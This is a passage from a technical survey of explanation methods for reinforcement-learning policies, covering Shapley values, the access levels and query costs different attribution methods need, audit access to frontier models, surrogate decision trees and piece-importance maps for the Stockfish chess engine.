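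*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values during training. Its algorithm, RSA2C, learns a policy and a state value. It computes Shapley values for the state value and uses them to adjust how the policy measures the similarity of two states, so that differences in high-scoring features count for more. Randomly sampling feature sets would be too slow to repeat throughout training, so RSA2C uses a mathematical shortcut instead.

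Li and colleagues report higher returns on three continuous-control tasks, with a modest increase in running time, and stable performance when they added noise to the observations. The higher returns suggest that the scores are a useful training signal, but do not confirm that the scores are accurate explanations. In SVERL's terms, the scores belong to the prediction game, so they may emphasise a feature that predicts the return without affecting which action is best.

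### Objections to the Shapley value

One objection is that these properties come from the fair division of money, and an explanation need not be a fair division. A person may want to know whether the agent would have acted differently without the angle, and the drop from 0.95 to 0.6 is more useful for that than the Shapley value of 0.375. Defenders can reply that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Banzhaf values, another rule from game theory, weight every feature set equally, but they do not always sum to the full change in output. If the output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, so the values sum to 0.75 rather than 1.

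Averaging also discards information about how features work together. In the road example, each line scored 0.5 whether the policy could manage with either line or needed both, although covering one line does harm only if it needs both. Reporting the outputs for the individual feature sets alongside the scores partly solves this, but it is impractical with as many as twenty features, though easy with two.

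People may also read more into the scores than they contain. Beechey and colleagues accept this criticism. In their view, a score shows only how much a feature contributed, and any theory about why needs its own test.

They also expect interpretation to become harder with thousands of features, as in images, and suggest scoring groups of features instead. The choice of groups affects the result. Suppose a policy outputs 1 only when its input includes every pixel of a 30-pixel paddle and a 2-pixel ball. If each pixel is a feature, all 32 score the same, so the paddle receives 94% of the credit. If each object is a feature, the paddle and the ball receive half each.

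## What access to the agent does each method need?

Every method described so far works for a user who has the policy network's weights, but few work directly if the user can only send in observations and watch the resulting actions.

### Four levels of access

The explainer, which is the person or program that computes the scores, can have one of four levels of access to the agent. The table illustrates each level with the invented cart-pole policy from the opening section, with the pole leaning slightly to the right.

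| Access | What the explainer obtains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | The chosen action | "Right" |
| Score | The action scores | Logits of 2.0 for right and 0 for left |
| Gradient | Derivatives of the scores with respect to the features | 10 for the pole's angle and 0.5 for the cart's position (logit for right) |
| Full | The weights and internal activations, with the ability to change them | The formulas for both logits |

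Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

Other writers define the levels of access differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access to inputs and outputs, grey-box access to some internal information, and white-box access to everything. They treat sampling probabilities as internal information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise place logits under grey-box access. But Puri and colleagues describe SARFA, which requires Q-values, as a method for black-box agents. A method described as black-box may therefore need only the agent's actions, or its action scores as well.

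The form of the scores also matters. Local blur, for example, adds up squared changes in the logits. An explainer who sees only probabilities can take their logarithms, but these differ from the logits by a shared amount:

$$\ln p_a = z_a - \ln \sum_{a'} e^{z_{a'}}$$

In the cart-pole example, the squared-change rule gives the cart's position a score of 1.0 and the pole's angle 0.25. With log-probabilities, position scores 0 and the angle scores 0.35, so the ranking reverses.

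### Needs that the levels leave out

Most perturbation-based methods require running the policy on edited observations. This is easy with a copy of the policy on a computer, but harder with a robot that reads its own camera. A log of past observations and actions is not enough, because it doesn't contain the policy's responses to edited observations, such as a frame with the ball blurred out. Shapley values with conditional fill-in are an exception because they use only real observations. For them, a log that includes the action scores can be enough if many of its entries agree on the known features.

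If the policy has a memory, the explainer also needs to save and restore it. The agents used by Greydanus and colleagues carry a memory vector from frame to frame, and the explainer must run the original and altered frames with the same vector to compare them fairly. If it can't set the memory, it has to replay the episode from the start for every altered frame. At step 500, a map with 256 altered frames would then take 128,000 queries. To score the memory itself, the explainer must be able to change the vector, because it does this by shrinking the vector slightly.

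Some scores depend on what happens after the action, and computing them usually requires a simulator. To compare the rewards of two actions fairly, the explainer has to return the simulator to the same state before each one. Some researchers edit the simulator instead of the observation, as Yang and colleagues did when they removed lines from the road. This keeps all later observations consistent with one another, whereas painting over a line in one frame changes only that frame.

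Several methods also need recorded observations to supply baseline values. Someone with access to the policy may not have access to these records, for example when they contain patient data.

### Methods and their needs

The table lists the lowest level of access at which each method works as its designers describe it.

| Method | Lowest access | Runs the policy on altered observations | Also needs |
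|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Gradient | No | |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | Yes | |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | Yes | A baseline observation |
| Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LRP | Full | No | |
| DeepSHAP | Full | No | Baseline observations |
| Occlusion, local blur | Score | Yes | |
| Object masking | Score | Yes | A template for each object |
| SARFA | Score, for every action | Yes | |
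| RISE, LIME | Score | Yes | |
| Kernel SHAP | Score | Yes | Recorded observations |
| Learned mask, action matching | Usually gradient | Yes | Recorded observations |
| Learned mask, reward matching | Action-only | Yes | Rewards from a simulator |
| Permutation importance | Action-only | Yes | Recorded observations |
| SVERL behaviour scores | Score | No | Recorded observations |
| SVERL outcome scores | Score | No | Usually a simulator |
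| Feature pruning | Full | No | A simulator or a model of the environment |

Perturbation-based methods need different levels of access, and not all of them work on a black-box agent. Local blur needs every logit to measure how the blur changes them. Its second map needs the state value, which a deployed agent may not output because it doesn't need it to choose actions.

SARFA compares the chosen action with the other actions, so it needs Q-values for all of them before and after the input is changed. In chess, removing a piece can make some moves illegal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal in both positions. Object masking needs less access because it uses only the Q-value of the original action. But the agent must output that value for the altered frame even if it would now choose another action.

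A learned mask needs derivatives if its network trains by ordinary gradient descent. If $\tilde o = o \odot m$ is the masked frame, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i} = o_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde o_i}$$

The right-hand side contains the derivative of the policy's output with respect to its input, so computing it requires gradient access. The reward-based mask of Yang and colleagues needs no gradients, only the policy's action for each masked frame and the environment's reward for that action.

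Gradient-based methods also differ in the access they need. An interface that returned only input derivatives would be enough for a plain gradient map, but not for Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation, which both use activations from inside the network.

### What one map costs

A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. Most perturbation-based methods need more computation as the number of features grows.

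| Method | Work for one observation |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies | 20 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 50 backward passes |
| Local blur on an 80 × 80 frame, in steps of 5 | 256 altered queries |
| Local blur on the same frame, at every pixel | 6,400 altered queries |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 features | 1,048,576 feature subsets |

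Marginal fill-in averages over several recorded observations for each of these $2^{20}$ subsets. With 100 observations per subset, this would take about 105 million queries, or 29 hours at 1,000 queries a second. The standard cart-pole task has four features, so it has only 16 subsets.

Query counts are only a rough guide to time, because a graphics processor can handle many altered frames at once. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for a simulated self-driving car, a blur map took 0.97 seconds on average and a plain gradient map 0.0021 seconds on the same machine. The car's camera took a picture every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 new frames arrived before each blur map was ready. That is too slow for a live display, but the delay hardly matters when reviewing a recorded drive.

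### Working from actions alone

With action-only access, the explainer cannot read the probability of an action, but can estimate it if the policy chooses at random according to its probabilities. The explainer submits the same observation $n$ times and counts how often the action occurs. If the true probabilities before and after an alteration are $p$ and $p'$, the standard error of the estimated change is

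$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{p'(1-p')}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. It is largest when both probabilities are 0.5, where it equals $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Keeping it at or below 0.05 in that case takes 200 samples per condition. A blur map has 256 altered frames plus the original, so it takes $257 \times 200 = 51{,}400$ queries, compared with 257 for an explainer with score access.

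The explainer can reduce the number of queries by sampling the original frame more often, because every altered frame is compared with it. With about 1,530 samples of the original and 107 of each altered frame, the standard error stays at 0.05 and the total falls to about 28,900 queries. Halving the standard error would still quadruple that total.

Even these maps would be noisy. If none of the 256 patches had any effect, about 12 on average would still show a change larger than two standard errors, or 0.10, by chance. Such a map can identify patches with large effects, but the explainer should retest any surprising patch with fresh samples.

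A deterministic policy always takes the same action for the same observation, so one query per patch is enough. But covering a patch shows an effect only if it changes the action. In the cart-pole example, setting the pole's angle to zero does not change the action, although the angle contributes half of the gap between the two logits.

The explainer can instead search each named variable for the value at which the action flips. The example policy pushes left once the angle falls below −0.05 radians, if nothing else changes. The explainer can check that the policy pushes left at −0.1 radians, then repeatedly halve the interval between −0.1 and 0.05. Five more queries locate the flip to within 0.005 radians. No change in the cart's position flips the action.

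Permutation importance can also use changes in the agent's chosen action, but it averages them over many observations. With 1,000 recorded observations and four features, one round of shuffling requires querying the agent on the 1,000 original observations and 4,000 altered ones. The standard error of each score is then at most 0.016 if the observations are independent. Successive frames of one episode resemble each other, so the real error would be larger.

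### Two scores for one sepsis policy

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* applies two methods with different access needs to the same policy. The test environment, ICU-Sepsis, comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features such as age and blood pressure. At each step, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

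The environment includes the probability of moving from each state to every other state under each treatment. COOL-MC, the software in the study, can therefore calculate the probability of survival exactly instead of estimating it from simulated patients. The trained policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751, which is the highest any policy can reach in this environment. The lowest is 0.633.

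Feature pruning removes feature $i$ by setting $W_{ji} = 0$ for every unit $j$ in the network's first layer, where $W_{ji}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$. COOL-MC then works out which states the edited policy can reach and calculates its survival probability. The feature's score is the drop in survival probability. As described, the method needs full access to the agent, as well as the environment's transition probabilities.

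Permutation importance only queries the policy, so it needs neither the weights nor the transition probabilities. Shuffling each feature once across all 716 states takes about 34,000 queries.

The most important feature by both methods was the amount of intravenous fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing it caused the largest fall in survival, and permutation ranked it first in 93.4% of states. The study suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail where past doses and the patient's condition are less closely linked than in this model.

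The difference in access is smaller than it appears. A unit in the first layer computes

$$h_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,o_i + b_j$$

before applying its activation function, where $b_j$ is a constant. Setting all the weights from feature $i$ to zero has the same effect as setting $o_i$ to zero. An explainer who can edit observations could therefore compute the same pruning score from actions alone, as long as the transition probabilities are available.

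The same equation shows that pruning uses zero as its baseline. If the features enter the network in their original units, zero is an ordinary value for the previous fluid dose but impossible for a living patient's blood pressure. Pruning would then test some features with realistic changes and others with unrealistic ones.

Transition probabilities are harder to do without. With only a simulator, the explainer would have to estimate survival by running many episodes. At a survival probability near 0.875, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 1,100 episodes, or more than 50,000 for all 47 features. Without a simulator or the transition probabilities, the explainer can still compute permutation importance but not the effect on survival.

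### Training a policy to have cheap maps

Xing and colleagues tried to combine the speed of gradient maps with the clarity of blur maps. Their method, DIGR, trains a new policy whose plain gradient maps resemble the original policy's blur maps. It builds on policy distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce an existing network's outputs.

The method first computes blur maps of the original policy for a set of recorded frames. It then trains the new policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise a loss with two parts, which in simplified form is

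$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[B_i \le \lambda\right] G_i + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $B_i$ is the original policy's blur score for pixel $i$, and $G_i$ is the new policy's gradient score. Both are rescaled so that the highest score in each map is 1. The bracket equals 1 when the blur score is at or below the threshold $\lambda$, set to 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The first part therefore penalises gradients at pixels that are unimportant according to the blur map. The second part keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to those of the original policy $\pi$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

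This moves the time spent on blurring from use to training. The driving task needed 2,500 blur maps, which would take about 40 minutes at 0.97 seconds each. The new policies performed about as well as the originals in three tasks. They were also much more robust than the originals to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to make a policy fail.

Xing and colleagues measured the quality of the maps in a small grid world where a red agent has to fetch a green object. They counted the agent and the green object as important and empty tiles as unimportant. They left out walls and other objects. The last column is the chance that a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one.

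| Map | Policy | Total score on important pixels | Total score on empty tiles | Chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Original | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation | Original | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Local blur | Original | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradient | New | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The new policy's maps are much cleaner than the original's plain gradient maps. But guided backpropagation did almost as well on the original policy without retraining, so this test is only weak evidence that retraining is worth the extra work. The test also measures how well the maps match human expectations, not how well they match what the policy uses.

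The gradient score has a blind spot of its own. For each pixel, Xing and colleagues use

$$\left|\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid o)}{\partial o_i}\right|$$

This score is half the size of the derivative of $\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)^2$, a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and a pixel shifts probability from the first action to the second. The two effects cancel, so the pixel scores zero even though it influences which action the policy prefers.

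DIGR can train its new policy with score access alone, because both the blur maps and the distillation use only the original policy's action probabilities. The resulting maps explain the new policy, which works if it replaces the original, as Xing and colleagues intend. If the original stays in use, the maps may not apply to it, because the two policies could take similar actions while relying on different features.

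### What outside auditors and users get

A developer has full access to its own agents, while outsiders have only the access the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which covers the leading AI companies, reports that outside assessors were often limited to black-box access through an API, an interface for sending queries from a program, and that access to model internals was "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had a week or less with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to models but doesn't specify what that means.

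Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A limited number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor tries. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box explanation methods can only alter inputs and compare outputs, and Casper and colleagues consider the resulting explanations often misleading. White-box access also allows gradient-based methods and the study of internal activations.

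Their point about explanations applies only partly to importance scores. Editing an observation shows the true effect of that edit, and gradients can mislead too, for example when a policy is saturated. The greater benefit of full access is that an auditor can check one kind of evidence against another, as Hilton and colleagues did when they edited their CoinRun network to test what they had inferred from the scores.

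Mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional auditor, replies that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, not how it reasons. The author prefers to examine complete records of how a system treated real people. This suits systems with a long history of use, but a new agent has no such records. The sepsis policy illustrates the disagreement. It achieved the best possible survival in its model, so testing outcomes in that model would have found no fault, but the importance scores raised a concern about how it would perform elsewhere.

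*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that stronger access carries more risks, including the loss of trade secrets. In the invented cart-pole policy, the derivatives of the two logits are the policy's weights, so anyone who sees the derivatives can copy the policy. Large networks are much harder to copy, but Charnock and colleagues warn that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that gradients and activations make it easier to recover its parameters.

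Casper and colleagues answer that safeguards can reduce these risks. An API could run an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and return the results without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing an API that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. An API that returned only saliency maps would reveal less than one that returned raw derivatives, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's software to compute the maps correctly.

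Users of commercial language-model agents, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, often have little more than action-only access. For such an agent, the observation is the text it has received so far, and an action might be a call to a tool that deletes a file. Users can edit their own instructions and query the agent again, but they may not see any action scores. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, confirms only that supported settings differ between models.

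The agent's written reasoning acts as a kind of memory, but users may be unable to read or edit it. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. According to documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, users also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they must send back unchanged in longer conversations. They therefore can't delete one step of the reasoning to see whether the agent's action changes.

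They can still delete sentences from the instructions and count how often the agent makes the same tool call. With 30 sentences of instructions, getting a standard error of 0.05 would take up to 6,200 runs of the agent, including the runs with the original text.

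## What can be done when the policy is not differentiable?

Some policies have no useful gradient, even when the explainer has full access to them. The derivative of a decision tree's output, for example, is zero almost everywhere. The explainer can instead alter features and compare outputs, estimate a gradient from many queries, train a differentiable imitator, or read the policy's rules directly.

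### Policies without a usable gradient

Decision trees, rule lists and hand-written programs choose actions by comparing values with thresholds. Researchers often build such policies because people can read them. Saulières lists 12 works that learn a policy as a set of rules, 10 that learn a decision tree and 3 that learn a program.

Search-based planners, such as chess engines, choose a move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. They score each move by the position it is predicted to lead to. Changing the value of any other position has no effect until the change is large enough that a different line of play suddenly looks best. The input is often discrete too, since a square on the board either holds a knight or doesn't.

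Some neural networks use hard attention, which picks one patch of the image and ignores the rest, and others round their internal values to whole numbers to run faster. The derivative of a rounding step is zero, so backpropagation returns zero for everything before that step. Developers often train such networks with the straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative as 1 during the backward pass. The estimator also produces importance scores, but they describe a network without the rounding.

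The owner of a differentiable policy may also withhold its gradients. This case is easier than the others because the gradient exists, and an explainer with score access can approximate it by querying the policy.

### Environments, rewards and evolution

Gradient attribution does not require a differentiable environment, because the derivative $\partial f(o)/\partial o_i$ involves only the policy and one fixed observation. Atari games, for example, are discontinuous programs with whole-number rewards, but researchers have computed gradient maps for Atari agents since at least 2015. The environment matters only when the score depends on what happens after the action, as with the reward-based masks of Yang and colleagues.

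A policy trained by evolution can also be differentiable. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to the weights of many copies of a network and keeps the copies that collect the most reward. The algorithm never computes a gradient, but if the final network consists of standard layers, an explainer can backpropagate through it. Developers can also train a policy with gradients and then convert it into a form that has none.

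### A threshold rule

Suppose a cart-pole policy follows the rule "push right if $\theta + 0.5\omega$ is above 0, otherwise push left", where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity. At $\theta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.1$ the sum is 0.15, so the policy pushes right. The output $f$ is 1 for right and 0 for left.

Suppose a policy pushes right when the sum of the angle and the velocity is above 0, and the angle is 0.1 and the velocity is 0.05. A tiny change in either feature leaves the sum above 0, so the derivative of the action with respect to each feature is zero. Setting the angle to zero leaves a sum of 0.05, and setting the velocity to zero leaves 0.1, so the policy still pushes right. The action changes only when both features are set to zero, because the sum is then exactly 0. A method that hides one feature at a time would therefore assign no importance to either,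 although they are the only features the policy uses.

Shapley values give each feature one half, as they did for the two interchangeable road lines. The scores are equal even though the rule gives the angle twice the weight. They also depend on the baseline, which lies exactly on the threshold. If the baseline were 0.01 for both features, the policy would push right even with both hidden, and both scores would be zero.

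### Estimating a gradient from queries

Finite differences replace the derivative with the effect of a step of size $h$ in each direction:

$$S_i = \frac{f(o + h e_i) - f(o - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. The method takes two queries per feature, or 8 for the four cart-pole sensors and 56,448 for an Atari observation with 28,224 pixel values. If the policy is smooth, the estimate approaches the true derivative as $h$ shrinks, until $h$ is so small that rounding in the reported scores distorts the estimate.

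For the threshold rule, the estimate approaches zero instead. A larger step helps only if it crosses the threshold. With a step of 0.1, both features score zero. With a step of 0.2, the angle scores 2.5 and the velocity scores zero. With a step of 0.4, both score 1.25.

A smoothed gradient estimate adds random noise to all features at once. It differentiates the average output over noisy copies of the observation, which changes smoothly even if the policy's output jumps:

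$$f_\sigma(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(o + \sigma u)\big]$$

Here $u$ contains an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each feature, and $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. With $N$ noisy copies, the estimated slope is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(o + \sigma u_n) - f(o)\big)\,u_{n,i}$$

If the policy stops pushing right only on the copies with a smaller angle, the products for the angle are positive, and so is its score. Subtracting $f(o)$ reduces the variance of the estimate. It doesn't change the expected value, because the noise has zero mean.

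The threshold rule is simple enough to calculate the slopes exactly. The noise in $\theta + 0.5\omega$ has a standard deviation of $s = \sigma\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}$, or about $1.118\sigma$. The slopes are therefore

$$\frac{\partial f_\sigma}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.15}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial f_\sigma}{\partial \omega} = \frac{0.5}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.15}{s}\right)$$

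where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

| Noise width | Average output | Slope for the angle | Slope for the velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The copies almost never cross the threshold when the noise is narrow, but wide noise includes many states far from the one being explained. A width of 0.1 is almost 6 degrees for the angle, about half the tilt that ends an episode. The angle's slope is always twice the velocity's here, which matches the weights in the rule. For a policy with several thresholds, this ratio may change with the noise width, because wider noise reaches thresholds that narrow noise misses.

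The estimate also takes many queries. At a width of 0.1, about 2,400 noisy copies are needed to reduce the standard error of the angle's slope to 0.1. The same copies can be used for both features.

SmoothGrad, despite the similar name, cannot help here because it averages the derivatives at the noisy copies, which are all zero for a threshold rule. The smoothed estimate averages the outputs instead, so it can detect a jump between them.

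### Surrogate policies

One option is to train a surrogate policy, a second model that imitates the original, and explain the surrogate instead. The original can take any form, because training the surrogate requires only the original's outputs. Saulières lists 17 works that use decision trees as surrogates, 9 that use graphs and 5 that use programs.

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns a policy into a decision tree in a loop:

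1. Run the original policy and record its observations, actions and Q-values.
2. Train a tree to predict the actions, with more examples from states where a mistake is costly.
3. Run the tree in the environment and record what the original policy would do in the states the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the training data, return to step 2, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

The tree's own mistakes can lead it into states that the original policy never visits, and step 3 provides examples for those states. Step 2 weights each observation by

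$$w(o) = V(o) - \min_a Q(o, a)$$

which is the difference between the state value and the Q-value of the worst action. When the pole is nearly upright, either push is harmless and the weight is small. When it is about to fall too far, one push may end the episode, so the weight is large. An explainer without Q-values has to leave out the weights.

A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. If angles from −0.2 to 0.2 and velocities from −0.4 to 0.4 are all equally likely, a tree with the single test "angle above 0" agrees with the threshold rule in 75% of states. A tree with 15 tests can reach about 97%, but is much harder to read.

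Linear model trees put a linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed answer. Liu, Schulte and colleagues used such trees to imitate Q-values in 2018. For the threshold rule, a single leaf with the formula $\theta + 0.5\omega$ would be enough, and its coefficients could serve as importance scores. But with many leaves, the coefficients change abruptly at the borders between them, so two nearly identical observations can receive very different scores.

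A neural network can also serve as the surrogate, which makes every gradient-based method available. But the size of its gradient depends on how the network was trained. Suppose the imitator gives pushing right the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta + 0.5\omega)}}$$

With any positive $k$, it prefers the same action as the threshold rule. At the example observation, the slope with respect to the angle is 1.49 if $k = 10$ and about 0.00003 if $k = 100$. Training for longer often has the same effect as a larger $k$.

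#### The risk of explaining the imitator

The main risk is that an accurate explanation of the surrogate may be false of the original policy. Suppose the pole's angle and velocity always have the same sign in the recorded play. The tree "push right if the angle is above 0" then matches the threshold rule perfectly on this data, and every explanation of the tree will give the velocity no importance. But at an angle of 0.02 and a velocity of −0.1, the original pushes left and the tree pushes right.

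High agreement on ordinary play therefore doesn't show that the surrogate and the original policy use the same features. The explainer should also compare them on altered observations, especially ones where features that are usually correlated vary independently. The explainer can also treat the surrogate's scores as suggestions and test the highest-scoring features on the original policy.

### When the policy is a tree

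#### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees, given its own rule for filling in hidden features. In its usual form, it follows both branches of any test on a hidden feature and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. It handles all the feature sets together as it moves down the tree, so its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each added feature.

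Suppose a tree pushes right if the angle is above 0. Otherwise, it pushes right only if the velocity is above 0.2. Half of the training records have an angle above 0, and 20% of the others have a velocity above 0.2. For an observation with an angle of 0.1 and a velocity of 0.1, the tree pushes right, and TreeSHAP uses these values:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Angle | 1 |
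| Velocity | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The angle scores 0.45 and the velocity −0.05, which add up to the full change of 0.4. The tree did not test the velocity for this observation, but the velocity still receives a score because of the branch for angles of zero or below, where a velocity of 0.1 would lead to a left push.

The scores also depend on the training records. If 90% of the records had an angle above 0, the same tree would have different scores for the same observation. If the tree is a surrogate, the Shapley values are exact only for the surrogate.

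#### Reading the rules

For the same observation, reading the tree shows more simply that the policy pushed right because the angle was above 0. This needs no baseline, noise or extra queries. Reading the threshold rule is just as informative, since the sum is 0.15 and the push would change if the angle fell by 0.15 or the velocity by 0.3.

Direct reading becomes harder as the policy grows. A path of ten tests through a decision tree lists the conditions that held but doesn't rank them by importance, and some tests may have made no difference because both branches lead to the same action. A program may combine the features into intermediate variables with no obvious meaning. With hard attention, a person can see which patch the network selected, but not why the network selected it.

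#### Differentiable decision trees

Silva and colleagues proposed a way to train a readable tree with gradients in 2019. Each node replaces its hard test with a smooth one:

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot o - c)}}$$

Here $\mu(o)$ is the weight given to the "yes" branch, $w$ holds one weight per feature, $c$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ controls how sharp the test is. The tree outputs an average of all its leaves, each weighted by the branches leading to it. Every part is differentiable, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the tree.

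After training, the developer converts the differentiable tree into an ordinary one by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and replacing the smooth curve with a hard threshold. For example, a node with weights of 1 for the angle and 0.5 for the velocity, and a threshold of 0, becomes "angle above 0".

This conversion can change the policy. In the earlier example, with evenly spread states, the smooth and hard nodes would give more weight to different branches a quarter of the time. The developer therefore has to test the converted tree separately, and the smooth tree's gradients don't explain it. The method also produces a new policy, so it can't directly explain an existing one.

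### Explaining the Stockfish chess engine

Puri and colleagues used SARFA to explain the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 10. This version judged positions with a hand-written formula and searched with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play once they can no longer affect the choice. Neither part was differentiable, so gradient-based methods could not be used.

The engine's score for each legal move serves as the Q-value. Each removed piece requires another round of scoring. The kings have to stay on the board, so there are at most 30 rounds in addition to the original.

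Because each round includes a new search, the scores can reflect events several moves ahead. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen by capturing a pawn on h7. The black king must take the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a white bishop guards the king's escape square. The SARFA map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop.

The map also changes with the move. In another position, the map for a queen move to d4 highlights a pawn on g7 that the queen would protect from there. The maps for two alternative moves do not highlight that pawn.

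#### Moves that disappear

SARFA compares only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed, so removing a rook excludes all its moves. The scores of different pieces are therefore computed from different sets of moves.

The formula cannot score the piece that makes the chosen move. Removing the queen makes the queen sacrifice impossible, so the altered position has no Q-value for that move. The published map still highlights the queen, so the software must assign its score by some separate convention.

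Scoring every move also conflicts with how Stockfish normally works. Its official FAQ recommends calculating only the best move, because scoring alternatives takes resources away from finding it. Stockfish has also since rescaled its scores, so an advantage of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning instead of roughly one pawn. SARFA depends on the scale of the Q-values, so its maps from different Stockfish versions may not be comparable.

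#### Positions that cannot be altered

SARFA never removes a king, and it skips any other piece whose removal would create an illegal position. As a result, it can miss pieces that matter in real games. Suppose it is White's turn, and a white bishop stands between a white rook and the black king. Moving the bishop would give check from the rook, which is often a strong threat. But removing the bishop would leave Black in check on White's turn, which the rules do not allow, so the bishop would receive no score.

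Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* uses Stockfish 17.1 to calculate Shapley values for the pieces. If removing pieces creates an illegal position, the software gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it records a draw.

Both fixes can distort the scores. In the bishop example, White would lose its turn as well as the bishop, and the score would combine the two effects. Recording a draw has a larger effect when one side is winning. If White's chance of winning is 0.97, scoring an altered position as 0.5 creates a drop of 0.47 that may have nothing to do with the missing pieces.

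The kings stay on the board in this method too, so neither receives a score. In one position that Spinnato examines, the best move is a quiet king move, but the method cannot credit the king for it. Moving the king to a neighbouring square would test the effect of where the king stands rather than the effect of its absence.

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, reports a critical error and shuts down if it receives an invalid position. A perturbation-based explainer therefore has to check that each altered board is valid before sending it to the engine.

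#### Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

Spinnato's method explains a chess engine's evaluation of a position rather than its choice of move. It first converts the evaluation into a probability that White wins, because engines represent a forced checkmate with arbitrarily large numbers.

| Pieces besides the kings | Probability that White wins |
|---|---|
| Two rooks and queen | 0.50 |
| Rook on e4 and queen | 0.28 |
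| Rook on e3 and queen | 0.28 |
| Two rooks | 1.00 |
| Rook on e4 | 0.98 |
| Rook on e3 | 0.98 |
| Queen | 0.02 |
| None | 0.50 |

The Shapley values are 0.28 for each rook and −0.56 for the queen, which add up to zero. Removing one piece at a time would give about 0.22 for each rook and −0.50 for the queen, which don't add up to zero.

The number of boards doubles with each piece, so Spinnato gives about 14 pieces besides the kings as a practical limit. A position of that size took around five minutes on a laptop, and a game starts with 30 such pieces. To save time, the study gave the engine 5 seconds for the original position but only 0.1 seconds for each altered one. Part of a score may therefore reflect the shorter search instead of the missing piece.

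### Stockfish's evaluation since then

Stockfish no longer uses the hand-written formula it had when Puri and colleagues studied it. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that versions up to 11 calculated the evaluation from chess concepts such as piece activity and game phase. The developers added a neural network in August 2020, and the table lists the main changes from that point on.

| Version | Evaluation |
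|---|---|
| Up to 11 | Hand-written formula |
| 12 | Neural network added, hand-written formula kept |
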